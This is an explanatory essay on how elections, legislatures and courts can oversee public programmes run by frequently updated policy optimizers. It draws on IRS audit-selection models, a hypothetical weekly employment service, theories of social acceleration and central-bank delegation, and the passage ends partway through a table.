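# Democratic Oversight of Public Policies That Software Continuously Updates

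## Policies that software keeps adjusting, and the pace of elections, legislatures and courts

A policy optimizer is software that repeatedly adjusts the rules of a public programme to improve a measured outcome. The programme might pay a benefit, select tax returns for audit or assign unemployed people to training courses. Governments have always revised such programmes, but usually through a statute, a regulation or an instruction to staff, each with an author and a date. An optimizer makes the revisions itself, using data on the results of earlier decisions, and can do so every week. The institutions citizens use to control public policy work more slowly. Voters choose a government every few years, legislatures often take months or years to amend a law, and a court may rule on a decision long after the agency has replaced the rules behind it. Democratic oversight of continuously updated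 policy concerns what these institutions can still control, and how, when the policy changes many times between reviews.

Few public systems today fully meet this definition, but many agencies use software that learns from data. Tax authorities adopted it quickly. The share that reported using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025).

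### The loop

A policy optimizer applies its current rules to a group of people, records what happens to them, uses the results to adjust the rules, and applies the new rules to the next group. Its objective is the outcome it has to improve, including the weight given to each part of that outcome. An employment service might put three-quarters of the weight on earnings after six months and one quarter on life satisfaction; changing the weights to half and half would change the objective. An update is any change to the rules, thresholds or model that the optimizer applies to people, and a version is the exact state of the system between two updates. Two people in identical circumstances can therefore be treated differently because one applied on a Friday and the other on the following Monday, after an update.

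*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) formally describes the loop for public agencies. At each time step, which can be a tax year or a week, the agency has N cases, knows certain features of each, and can act on only m of them, usually a small fraction. Each case has a reward, its contribution to the objective, which the agency learns only by acting on the case. For example, an inspector finds out how many hygiene violations a restaurant has by visiting it. The agency's task is to choose cases that maximize the total reward over all steps.

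An agency learns only about the cases it picks, because the rewards from the others stay hidden. A tax authority that audits only builders collects no evidence about dentists. A good optimizer therefore uses part of its budget on cases that look unpromising (exploration) and the rest on those that look best (exploitation). In online advertising, where engineers have used these methods most, exploration wastes a few clicks. In a public programme, it can mean auditing an honest taxpayer or sending someone on a course that the software rates second best, partly to learn something. Henderson and colleagues warn against applying the methods used in advertising to public programmes unchanged.

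They also argue that many agencies already run this loop informally. Inspectors visit some sites, note where they found problems, and use those findings to draw up next year's list. They say that writing the process down as an algorithm helps oversight because it leaves data that an inspector general or a legislator can examine, whereas an investigator's hunch does not. This is a fair point about records, but overseers may not have time to read them.

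### Three kinds of update

Suppose an employment service offers intensive coaching to everyone whose predicted risk of staying unemployed for a year exceeds 60%.

Refitting means estimating the model again on newer data. The threshold is still 60%, but a machinist whose estimated risk was 58% last month is now at 63% and qualifies. Nobody has rewritten a rule, so the published criteria look the same as before.

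Changing a threshold or rule might mean lowering the cutoff from 60% to 55%, or adding a condition, such as excluding people who had coaching in the past year. Changing the objective goes further and alters what the service is trying to achieve. For example, the service might rank people by how much coaching would raise their life satisfaction instead of by their risk of long unemployment.

All three can change who gets help, and the least visible kind does not always have the smallest effect. A refit after a recession can redirect more money than a small change to the threshold. Outcomes can also shift without any update. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, notes that the same algorithm can perform quite differently as the data it processes change. Engineers use "model drift" to mean a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and its predictions. Policy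 drift, by contrast, is a large change in what a policy does that builds up from small updates nobody decided on as a whole.

### How governments update their systems today

Much government automation does not learn. Engstrom (2024) notes in *The Automated State* that many of the best-known failures involved hard-coded lists of if-then statements that someone could have printed and followed by hand. Such a system changes when a person edits it. Governments that do use AI mostly use it for purposes other than making policy. In *Algorithmic Government*, a paper for a New Zealand think tank, Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026) cite a European Union analysis of 250 cases, which found that AI chiefly supported service delivery and internal management, and that relatively few cases assisted policy decisions. Systems that make decisions, learn from the results and adjust, all at high frequency, are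 rare. The usual example is Greece's Eva, which chose which arriving travellers to test for the coronavirus in 2020 and learned from the results.

Tax-audit selection lies between the fixed rule and the full optimizer. The United States is the best-documented case because two official auditors have examined the models used by its tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Much of the detail comes from *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

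The IRS uses a two-stage process to decide what to audit on some individual returns. A statistical formula in use since 1969 scores returns and picks candidates for audit. A newer model then identifies which issues on those returns to examine. It learns how the lines of a tax return normally relate to each other, computes an expected amount for each line the taxpayer filled in, and scores the line by the gap between the expected and reported amounts. The three most suspicious issues go to an examiner, who can ignore them or add others. The model runs about six times for each tax year, learning from additional returns as they arrive, and the scores are final after the last run. A second model, which scores corporations with assets of $10 million to $250 million, runs at least twice per tax year. For the largest partnerships, the IRS builds a new model every year.

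This refitting is routine, but it is only part of the loop, because the models learn from filed returns and do not always incorporate later audit results. This is partly because many audits finish too late. Audits of 2021 returns began in October 2022 at the earliest, and most were still open when the model made its last run for that year in February 2023. Audits of large businesses that closed in fiscal 2023 took more than a year on average. TIGTA still recommended feeding audit results back into the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no established process for showing whether the models did better than the methods they replaced.

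IRS officials resist a fixed timetable for updating the models in a related pilot, which uses AI to choose returns for research audits. They plan to check the models' performance every year and update them when new data show a need, according to the follow-up notes to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In May 2025 the officials said work on a procedure for validating the updates was on hold because of competing priorities.

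Thresholds and rules also change often, but people change them. The IRS sets the risk levels in the research pilot and reconsiders them as conditions change. A former Treasury Secretary directed the agency not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households earning under $400,000. An appointed politician thus set a limit in words that voters could understand. The IRS research staff told TIGTA that this directive would constrain another model, still in testing, that would select individual returns for audit.

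The same test model shows how a technical decision can contain an unstated choice of objective. In the pilot, it brought in more money per hour of audit work, but more of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed, so it put more compliant people through an examination. No amount of new data can determine which result matters more. The IRS has not decided whether to deploy the model.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, measured how a model's objective changes who gets audited. More accurate models that predicted only whether a taxpayer had misreported concentrated audits further on people with low and middle incomes. When the researchers had the models predict the amount misreported instead, audit rates rose roughly with income and the audits brought in more revenue. When they optimized the return on each dollar of audit cost, audits fell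 almost entirely on lower-income taxpayers. A legislator could easily regard all three objectives as the same instruction to catch more cheating. Leaving a characteristic out of the data also does not prevent disparities in the results. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process was race-blind.

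*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) simulated a full loop of selecting tax returns and learning from the results, using real research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year the algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, so its choices for 2008 rested on what it knew from 2006. Random selection recovered $12.7 million over the whole period. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of average underreporting across all taxpayers was off by about 16%. The agency uses that average to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, and policymakers rely on the estimate. An algorithm that pursued revenue alone would therefore have given its overseers a distorted measure of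 the problem it was meant to solve. A third method, which kept a controlled element of chance in the selection, recovered $41.5 million with an average error of 0.4%, though its estimates varied much more from one run to the next.

IRS practice remains well short of that. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 AI uses in the agency's inventory in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022, and most were still in development. In most of those for compliance and fraud, the software produces a risk score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue it. The software may not become more capable, either. After the staff cuts of 2025, IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would mean fewer results for retraining the models, and the team that governs AI at the agency had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

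### The tempos side by side

The table compares the pace of some democratic and legal processes with that of a hypothetical optimizer that updates weekly and the IRS model for individual returns, which runs six times a year.

| Process | Time | Weekly updates in that time | IRS model runs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the US House of Representatives | 2 years | 104 | about 12 |
| Term of a US president | 4 years | 208 | about 24 |
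| Longest term of the UK House of Commons | 5 years | 260 | about 30 |
| From executive order to statute on federal AI inventories (GAO) | about 2 years | about 104 | about 12 |
| Audit of AI at the IRS (GAO) | 23 months | about 100 | about 12 |
| Lawsuit in the example below (assumed) | 18 months | 78 | about 9 |

Electoral terms are fixed or capped by law, but the time it takes to pass a statute varies widely. A bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors must start again. A December 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. But Congress passed its main coronavirus relief law in March 2020 within two weeks of the bill's introduction. Legislatures are slow mainly because many people have to agree on many subjects, and they reach agreement faster in an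 emergency.

Courts vary as much in speed. A judge can suspend a policy within days, but a full case can take years. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused thousands of people and, as Engstrom recounts, gave them only a few days to respond. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the state's supreme court confirmed that they could seek damages. That case was unusually long. The 18 months in the table is an illustrative assumption.

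Finding out that a system exists can take as long as responding to it through elections, legislatures or courts. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot possible insider threats among users of its computer systems, but the tool did not appear in the agency's AI inventory until June 2025, 31 months later.

### An employment service that updates every week

The following sections use one hypothetical case. A national employment service takes in 5,000 newly unemployed people each week. An optimizer decides whether each person gets job-search coaching, a training course, a wage subsidy for a new employer, or a light monthly check-in. Its objective is these people's life satisfaction, and it updates once a week. Each week's 5,000 decisions form a batch, because the service makes them all under one version of the optimizer before using their results to change anything.

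Life satisfaction is a well-being indicator, a measure of how people's lives are going rather than what they earn or produce. Some well-being indicators count conditions such as health or housing. Others come from surveys, which most often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked large samples that question since 2011 and publishes the results quarterly and annually. Many international comparisons use about a thousand interviews per country per year. No national figure of this kind is updated often enough to guide a weekly optimizer, so the service has to survey its own clients.

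One week of these answers gives limited information about which kind of help works best. If the service split the 5,000 people evenly among the four kinds of help, everyone replied, and the answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between any two kinds would have a margin of error of about 0.16 points. A real but modest benefit could easily be smaller than that. Many people will not reply, which widens the margin, and the benefits of a training course may appear months after the service asks. The optimizer can pool answers from many weeks to reduce the noise, but it still updates on partial evidence, as the IRS would have to if it did not wait for audits to close.

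Over a four-year term the service runs 208 versions and makes 1,040,000 decisions. If someone who receives only the monthly check-in challenges that decision in court, the judgment comes 18 months later, after the service has changed versions about 78 times. If the governing party campaigned on better help for the unemployed, its voters will be judging what were, strictly speaking, 208 different policies at the next election.

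### Five views

People disagree about whether this mismatch is a problem of speed, authority or tools. One view, which grew out of work on social acceleration (the thesis that technology, social change and the pace of life have all sped up in modern societies), is that speed moves power from legislatures to the executive, the only branch that can act at the system's pace. A second is that elected representatives should set the objective and delegate the adjustments to a specialised body, as many countries leave interest rates to a central bank. A third is that constant revision can be democratic if the public takes part in it. The strictest position is that no rule should change without human approval, even if the delay does harm. A fifth view is that legislatures and courts should accept the pace and use AI themselves to keep up.

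## The view that speed moves power from legislatures to the executive

The argument that speed favours the executive (presidents, ministers and the agencies under them) predates its application to software. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), the political theorist William Scheuerman argued that as social and economic life speeds up, governments have to revise their basic constitutional rules more often, and the work tends to go to whichever branch can act fastest. Much of this argument applies to a policy optimizer, but its premise that the pressure for speed comes from outside government often does not.

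### Slow legislatures and quick executives

Liberal thinkers since Montesquieu have expected legislatures to be deliberately slow. They hold that a law deserves obedience because people with different interests have argued over it, which a large and varied group cannot do quickly. Scheuerman cites *Federalist 70*, Alexander Hamilton's essay defending the proposed US constitution, which calls promptness in a legislature "oftener an evil than a benefit" but favours a single president who can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen's plan for a research project on democratic speed, describes lawmaking as oriented to the future, judging to the past and executive action to the present.

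Scheuerman (2024), in *Time and the Separation of Powers*, returned to these assumptions and compared the separation of powers to finely tuned clockwork that social acceleration can disrupt. Legislators who write rules for the next ten years have to guess what those years will be like. As society changes faster, their guesses get worse, and officials who can act at once make more of the corrections.

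Scheuerman took his account of speed from the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who distinguishes three forms of acceleration. The first is technological acceleration, which speeds up transport, communication and production. The second is the acceleration of social change, which means that jobs, family arrangements and customs don't last as long. According to the philosopher Bart Zantvoort's summary of Rosa, such changes took several generations until about 1800, so a son usually did his father's work. From then until about 1970, a man could choose an occupation but generally kept it for life. Since then, people have changed occupations within one working life. The third form is a faster pace of life, in which people fit more activities into each day. The pace can quicken even when technology saves time. For example, an email takes less time to write than a letter, but people now send so many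 that they spend longer on their correspondence.

Desynchronization is Rosa's term for the growing gap in pace between parts of society. Markets and technologies can speed up a great deal, but democratic politics cannot easily keep up because citizens and parties need time to form opinions and reach compromises. New problems arrive faster, so there are more decisions to make and less time for each. Politicians end up reacting to changes they once hoped to direct. Rosa calls the result a "frenetic standstill", in which constant activity brings little real change.

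### Four ways to update a constitution

A constitution is a hard case for this theory because its drafters intend it to last indefinitely. Vague wording helps for a time, but judges must reinterpret the right to privacy whenever information technology changes, and at some point a new reading amounts to a new rule. Scheuerman therefore compares four institutions that could update the constitution.

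Formal amendment has the strongest democratic legitimacy of the ways to change a constitution, but it is also the slowest. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states normally have to agree, and as few as 13 of the 99 state legislative chambers can block a proposal. When New Dealers proposed an amendment to secure the new welfare state, President Roosevelt replied that the country no longer had "the luxury of twenty-year lags". Scheuerman does not consider slowness a fault in itself, since it gives the public time to deliberate, but it becomes a handicap when everything else moves quickly.

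Courts can update a constitution faster by reinterpreting it, but this makes the constitution harder to read because judges tend to present large changes as ordinary interpretation. Judges also lack an electoral mandate to rewrite the basic rules. Legislatures have a better claim to represent the public, and in Britain, Parliament can change the constitution by ordinary statute. But a legislature that hurries gives up the deliberation that justified trusting it with the task. Scheuerman adds that a constitution legislators can easily amend fills up with detailed provisions, which soon go out of date and need amending again. Nineteenth-century American states wrote rules about railroads into their constitutions, and many were soon obsolete.

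If the executive is the branch best equipped for rapid action, and a fast-changing society especially values rapid action, then the executive should gain the most from acceleration. Its leaders also have a reason to exaggerate or even manufacture crises, because a crisis is the best argument for letting one person decide. The need for speed can also be persuasive without a crisis. New Dealers persuaded Congress to give the president more authority over foreign trade partly by pointing out that the chief executives of rival countries could act promptly. Scheuerman regards this shift of power as a danger because a single leader cannot speak for a whole people as plausibly as a large and divided assembly can. He concedes that only systematic empirical research could show whether acceleration has enlarged executive power.

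His remedies would make the democratic routes quicker. One, from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, would let a re-elected president propose an amendment, which Congress would have to ratify and voters would have to approve at the next two presidential elections. Even this procedure would take more than four years. Another, from the political theorist Andrew Arato, would make it fairly easy for governments to change how political institutions work, but keep basic rights and the independence of judges hard to alter.

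Scheuerman ends by doubting his argument's premise that executives are fast and legislatures are slow. A modern executive is a collection of agencies that often compete, and dictatorships can be slow. Legislators no longer spend weeks travelling to meet one another, and large numbers of people can now exchange views at once. Deliberation may not have to be as slow as Hamilton assumed, although Scheuerman leaves open whether fast deliberation would be any good.

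### Who gains in the employment service

Scheuerman and Rosa wrote about economies, technologies and constitutions, so applying their argument to the employment service takes some inference. Suppose the law requires the service to help unemployed people according to need, and a regulation that parliament has approved sets each kind of help's share of the budget. Parliament then lets an optimizer adjust those shares. In week 10 the optimizer starts moving people from training courses to wage subsidies, because clients with subsidies report higher life satisfaction. A parliamentary committee notices, opens an inquiry, hears witnesses and publishes a report, and the minister replies in week 44.

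By then the service has updated its rules another 34 times and assigned 170,000 more people. Colleges that ran the courses have laid off teachers, and employers have started to plan around the subsidy. The minister can truthfully answer that the rules the committee criticized are no longer in use.

Besides losing time, parliament has lost the power to block a change by withholding approval. Before the optimizer, a minister who wanted to move money from training to subsidies needed parliament's approval, and if no majority formed, the old division of the budget remained. Now the new division takes effect immediately and remains unless a majority forms against it. A divided parliament therefore leaves the optimizer's latest change in place, even if every member understands the system perfectly and reads every report on the day it comes out.

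How much power parliament loses depends on how much discretion the agency already had. If the law had always let officials divide the budget as they liked, parliament would lose little power to the optimizer. The power would come mainly from the caseworkers who used to decide whether a client needed a course or a phone call.

The minister may not gain much either. A minister who receives a one-page summary every Monday cannot check 5,000 decisions any better than a backbencher can. Practical control goes to the people who can change the objective, choose which survey answers count, decide how many clients to use for exploration, or switch the system off. They might be analysts deep inside the agency or employees of a contractor. Scheuerman's doubt about treating the executive as one person applies here, because power could move to "the executive" and still leave elected ministers almost as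 far from the decisions as the legislature is.

Tax-audit selection in the United States partly supports the thesis. IRS officials decide when to update the models, and a Treasury Secretary, not Congress, issued the directive on audit rates. But speed explains little of the executive's power here. The IRS was already choosing returns with a statistical formula in 1969, when no one was refitting models six times a year, so an agency can hold this kind of power for decades without frequent updates.

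The employment service is an even worse fit for Scheuerman's premise that outside pressure from a fast-moving economy and technology makes governments hurry. The causes of long-term unemployment rarely change from one week to the next, and the service updates weekly because somebody configured it that way. A sudden recession could give it a reason to hurry, just as Greece's Eva had to follow infection rates that could change within days. But in ordinary months, a minister who says that policy must move at the optimizer's pace is defending a software setting that parliament can ask to have changed.

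### Saward's reply

The political theorist Michael Saward makes this objection in a general form in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'* (2015). He thinks that Rosa, Scheuerman and others pay too much attention to large social structures and too little to what governments and politicians do about time. He sorts problems by how fast they move and whether they fall within a state's jurisdiction, and finds no necessary link between speed and loss of control. A government may be able to regulate fast-moving investment decisions within its borders, yet struggle with population ageing or climate change, which develop over decades.

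Politicians also manage how fast they appear to act. Saward gives the example of a mayor who promises urgent action in public but consults widely and takes her time in private. The reverse is more worrying with an optimizer. A minister could promise parliament a calm annual review of the employment service while the optimizer makes large changes each month to how the service's budget is divided.

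Saward sees the pace of a democracy as largely a matter of design. His proposed "slow democracy" includes parliamentary committees that can examine proposals away from outside pressure, formal pauses for public comment or pilot projects, and citizens' juries with enough time to weigh a policy. He would also give more decisions to local governments and self-governing associations, including some that deliver welfare, and entrench a wider set of rights, perhaps including a guaranteed minimum income. Some decisions could still be made quickly. For example, a legislature could let the employment service make small adjustments immediately but require a 60-day pause before the service moves more than 5% of its budget from one kind of help to another.

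A pause of this kind would give the committee time for a hearing, but the shift would still go ahead on day 61 unless a majority opposed it. The pause would therefore not restore the power parliament lost when the optimizer arrived. Parliament would regain that power only if large shifts lapsed without a vote in favour. Such a rule would take much more of its time, and governments that can act without parliament's approval have little reason to propose it.

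Saward shows that legislatures need not lose power when society speeds up. He offers less evidence that slow institutions survive when leaders want quick results, and he acknowledges that governments rarely give citizens' forums a formal role in decisions. His position is also closer to Scheuerman's than his criticism suggests. Saward reports that Scheuerman's 2004 book on liberal democracy and acceleration proposes giving citizens and legislatures more capacity to deliberate and decide, and moving some regulation to decentralized bodies. Both think institutions can affect whether legislatures lose power, but they disagree about how strongly acceleration shifts power to the executive. Simon Glezos, another theorist in this debate, goes further and argues that faster technology can itself widen popular participation.

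*The Need for Speed* (2021), a study of Danish government papers on digitalization from 2015 to 2020, gives Saward modest support. Until mid-2018, officials tended to present accelerating technology as inevitable; after that, they gave more attention to non-economic values. Technology did not slow down in 2018, so the change in tone suggests that governments have some choice about how much speed they treat as necessary. However, the study concerns only what officials wrote, so it does not show whether the government's timetable also changed.

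### Whether democracies really are too slow

Rosa's theory is difficult to test because he describes the three forms of acceleration as driving one another in a circle. He adds three outside forces, none of which comes first: capitalism speeds up technology, rising cultural expectations speed up the pace of life, and the division of society into specialized spheres speeds up social change. Van Kersbergen admires the theory but complains that Rosa avoids causal claims definite enough to check. Rosa does suggest one simpler sequence, in which a shortage of time leads people to adopt faster technology, which changes society, which quickens the pace of life. Van Kersbergen points out that this does not explain the original shortage. He considers the literature on acceleration and democracy, including Scheuerman's book, informative but too speculative to have inspired solid empirical research.

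This weakness directly affects the claim about executive power, because an executive can also grow through war, tighter party discipline or a larger welfare state. To separate acceleration from these causes, a researcher would need to measure social speed independently of how governments behave, and then show that more power moved to the executive where society sped up more.

Van Kersbergen and Vis (2022), in *Digitalization as a policy response to social acceleration*, describe a dilemma in which governments can either speed up their decisions and weaken democracy, or protect democratic procedures and solve fewer problems. They compared Denmark and the Netherlands to see how governments try to escape this dilemma, with digitalization as the proposed solution. Van Kersbergen has since written that governments vary greatly in their ability to adapt and that most are struggling to keep up.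 His examples include police forces trying to deal with cybercrime.

Legislatures may not always have to choose between acting quickly and keeping power from the executive. Congress passed its coronavirus relief law quickly without handing the decision to the president. Van Kersbergen's review of research on crises finds that democracies often adapt well to emergencies, but often by suspending their routine procedures. He wants to know what happens in ordinary times, when there is no emergency to justify suspending them.

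That is the aim of his current five-year project, which compares Denmark, Estonia, Germany, India, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2024. Aarhus University's *Slow-Motion Democracy* explains that the researchers do not assume that speed is good or slowness bad. They plan to build an index of technological change, social change and the pace of life in each country, then count changes to the law in four fields: the labour market, education, the internet and AI. The count will cover statutes, the decrees and administrative measures that governments issue under them, and, in common-law countries, judge-made law. Van Kersbergen predicts that where society changes faster, laws will become outdated sooner and lawmakers will amend them more often.

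Even a clear finding that laws are amended often could mean either that legislators write laws too poor to last or that they are keeping up rather well. To distinguish the two, the researchers plan to classify each change by whether it addresses a problem with an old law, repairs a recent one or responds to something new. Comparing the balance between statutes and decrees would test Scheuerman's thesis more directly. If speed moves power to the executive, decrees should make up a growing share of all legal change, and the share should grow most in the countries and fields that speed up most.

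The project will also test whether citizens want their governments to take shortcuts. In one planned survey experiment, respondents read about a gene-editing cure for a fatal disease whose long-term risks are unknown. Some read that the disease affects a small number of people, others that the number is rising rapidly, and the time needed to check for side effects is either one year or four. Respondents say whether the government should bypass normal democratic procedures to legalize the treatment quickly. Van Kersbergen expects more of them to say yes when the pressure is greater. In another experiment, some participants watch for the number 5 in a scrolling stream of digits while they decide who should solve a problem, which tests whether mental strain alone makes people more willing to defer to a single leader. If these predictions hold, part of the pressure on legislatures comes from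 voters, and a government's promise of an employment service that "never stops improving" could be popular.

Aarhus University's *Can democracy keep up with a fast-changing world?* cites the 140 executive orders that Donald Trump issued in his first 100 days in office, which reshaped major policies without input from Congress. The orders show how far a president can outpace a legislature. They are weaker evidence that social acceleration was the cause, because a president who wants to avoid Congress has reasons to use orders however fast society is changing.

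Power can also move from legislatures to bodies outside the executive. Van Kersbergen lists decisions that have moved to international organizations, courts, independent regulators and private standards bodies, and interprets these moves as weakening democracy in an attempt to decide faster. In the employment service, some control could similarly go to the company that supplies the optimizer, or to the one that runs the weekly survey and decides how to treat people who do not reply.

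### The pace of organizations

All these arguments assume that a government with fast software can act fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than how fast the technology improves. In medicine, for example, they note that AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

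They do not discuss the balance between legislatures and executives, but if they are right, an agency's own organization slows it down, and the gap in speed between the branches is narrower than the number of updates suggests. The IRS can rerun a model in far less time than its examiners need to close an audit. The employment service would face similar limits. On Monday, its optimizer might select 2,000 of the week's clients for a training course, but if the colleges have only 800 places, the other 1,200 will have to wait or get something else. Hiring teachers and opening new courses could take most of a year, so a committee that reports after eight months could still be in time to influence this part of the policy.

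Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing change can buy valuable time, but that people who treat existing procedures as fixed also hold up improvements. Because trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to ask whether trials could be made faster. A legislature could likewise ask whether a committee needs eight months to examine a change in training policy.

Organizational limits also protect parliament more against some changes than others. A new course needs teachers and a classroom, but moving someone from fortnightly coaching to a monthly check-in, stopping a payment, or selecting a tax return for audit needs only a changed database entry. Software can make these decisions and put them into effect on the same afternoon. Scheuerman's concern applies most strongly to these decisions, some of which are among the most harmful to people with little money if they stay wrong for eight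 months.

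## The view that democracy should set the goal and delegate the adjusting, as with central banks

In the employment service, parliament loses power because each update takes effect unless a majority stops it. Supporters of delegation would accept this for single updates and have parliament act earlier, by passing a law that fixes the objective, the budget and the limits on what the optimizer may do. Parliament would then leave the weekly adjustments alone and judge the results. Many countries already handle interest rates this way. Elected politicians decide what the central bank should achieve, the bank adjusts its interest rate to achieve it, and its officials answer for inflation.

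The best case for this arrangement is that legislators are better placed to choose a policy's goal than to adjust its details. They have a mandate to decide whether an employment service should put earnings, satisfaction or the people furthest from work first. They have no special skill in choosing between a 58% and a 60% risk of long-term unemployment as the threshold for coaching, and if they had to vote on all 208 updates in a term, they would approve most of them without scrutiny. If they set the objective instead, that one decision governs every update. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. On this view, an optimizer should have only instrument independence.

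The law might define the goal as clients' average life satisfaction six months after they register, fix the yearly budget, and guarantee a meeting every two weeks to anyone out of work for more than a year. A board of perhaps five people would have to run the optimizer and answer to a committee for its results, because software cannot be held accountable.

### Why governments give up control of interest rates

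The standard argument for independent central banks is that governments are tempted to abandon the policies they announce. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best policy afresh each period than by sticking to a rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce today is not the one the government will want to carry out tomorrow. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government announces that it will not build flood defences, to keep people from settling on a flood plain. People who expect it to relent build houses there anyway, and once the houses exist, building the defences is the best choice.

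Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied the idea to inflation. In each period the policymaker wants to minimize a loss:

L = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The first term is the harm from inflation, which rises with the square of inflation and is weighted by a. The second term is the gain from unexpected inflation, the size of which depends on b. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more workers and output rises for a while.

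Once people have formed their expectations, a little more inflation adds to the policymaker's loss at rate aπ and reduces it at rate b, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two rates are equal, at π = b/a. But the public can do the same calculation, so they expect inflation of b/a, and with no surprise, output doesn't rise. Putting π = πᵉ = b/a into the formula gives a loss of ½a(b/a)², or b²/(2a).

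A policymaker who could make a binding commitment would do better. People would expect the inflation rate the policymaker had committed to, so the second term would always be zero. The best commitment would then be to zero inflation, which gives a loss of zero. If a is 0.5 and b is 2, discretion instead produces 4% inflation and a loss of 4.

A promise of zero inflation is not credible, because the public knows the policymaker would gain by breaking it. If everyone believed the promise, the policymaker could set inflation at b/a and get a loss of −b²/2a, which is better than zero. Barro and Gordon showed that fear of losing a reputation can partly restrain the policymaker. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the formula above, a banker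 whose a is twice society's would halve inflation and cut society's loss to a quarter. However, once the model includes economic shocks, such a banker does too little to protect output from them.

The argument for delegating to central banks does not depend on speed. A legislature that could vote on interest rates every morning would face the same temptation, and might give in to it more often. Central banks are not especially fast either. The Bank of Canada makes eight scheduled interest-rate decisions a year, or 40 over a five-year mandate. The employment service would update 260 times in that period.

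### Whether independence lowers inflation

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand, Spain and Italy, which had some of the least independent, averaged more than 7%. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so, as the model predicts, the countries with low inflation did not seem to have lost output as a result.

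A comparison of sixteen countries cannot establish a cause, however. Adam Posen's *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) argued that where the financial industry strongly opposes inflation, it secures both low inflation and an independent bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) took account of other differences, such as openness to trade, and found that independence explained little. Later work gives the original finding more support. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan's *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) pooled the results of many studies and still found an effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez's *More Effective than We Thought* (2020) found lower inflation under more independent banks in 118 developing countries, with a stronger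 effect in the more democratic ones.

Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, though researchers still dispute by how much. This does not imply that delegation improves policies in which nobody faces the temptation that Barro and Gordon described.

### Credibility in the employment service

In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the trouble comes from choosing the best action afresh each period, after other people have made plans that are hard to reverse. A weekly optimizer does this. The problem can arise even when the policymaker is neither selfish nor short-sighted, so an optimizer doesn't avoid it by not having to stand for election.

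Suppose the service promises employers €400 a month for a year if they hire someone who has been out of work for a long time. By the fourth month the new worker knows the job, and most employers would keep them without the money. The optimizer stops some subsidies early as a test, detects almost no effect on those clients' life satisfaction, and moves the money elsewhere. Employers notice, so the next year they expect four months of subsidy instead of twelve and hire fewer people. The optimizer's comparisons between clients will not reveal the damage, because every employer now expects less, whichever group their worker is in.

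The theory behind central bank independence gives a reason for barring an optimizer from changing some things. Parliament could forbid it to change the terms for anyone already on a course or a subsidy. This would take only a sentence in a statute and wouldn't require an independent agency. The credibility problem barely exists for the choice between coaching and a monthly check-in for new clients, because few people will have arranged their lives around it.

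Before an election, a minister might be tempted to have the service push people into short courses so that fewer of them count as unemployed, or to drop an unflattering question from the client survey. Parliament therefore has good reason to keep the objective and the survey out of the minister's hands. But a central bank's independence mainly protects its instrument, the interest rate, because that is what politicians are tempted to manipulate. In the employment service, they are tempted mostly to manipulate the objective and the measurement, so the case for delegating the weekly adjustments has to rest on expertise and speed.

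### Tucker's and Blinder's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that the need for expertise alone does not justify insulating an agency from elected politicians, because ministers can take expert advice, in public if need be, and still make the decision themselves. For him, the main justification is that politicians find it hard to keep commitments. He lists conditions that a policy should meet before a legislature hands it to an independent agency. The table applies them to an inflation target and to the employment service.

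| Tucker's condition | Inflation target | Employment service |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify a goal and monitor it | Yes | Partly: it can measure satisfaction, but someone must choose the weights |
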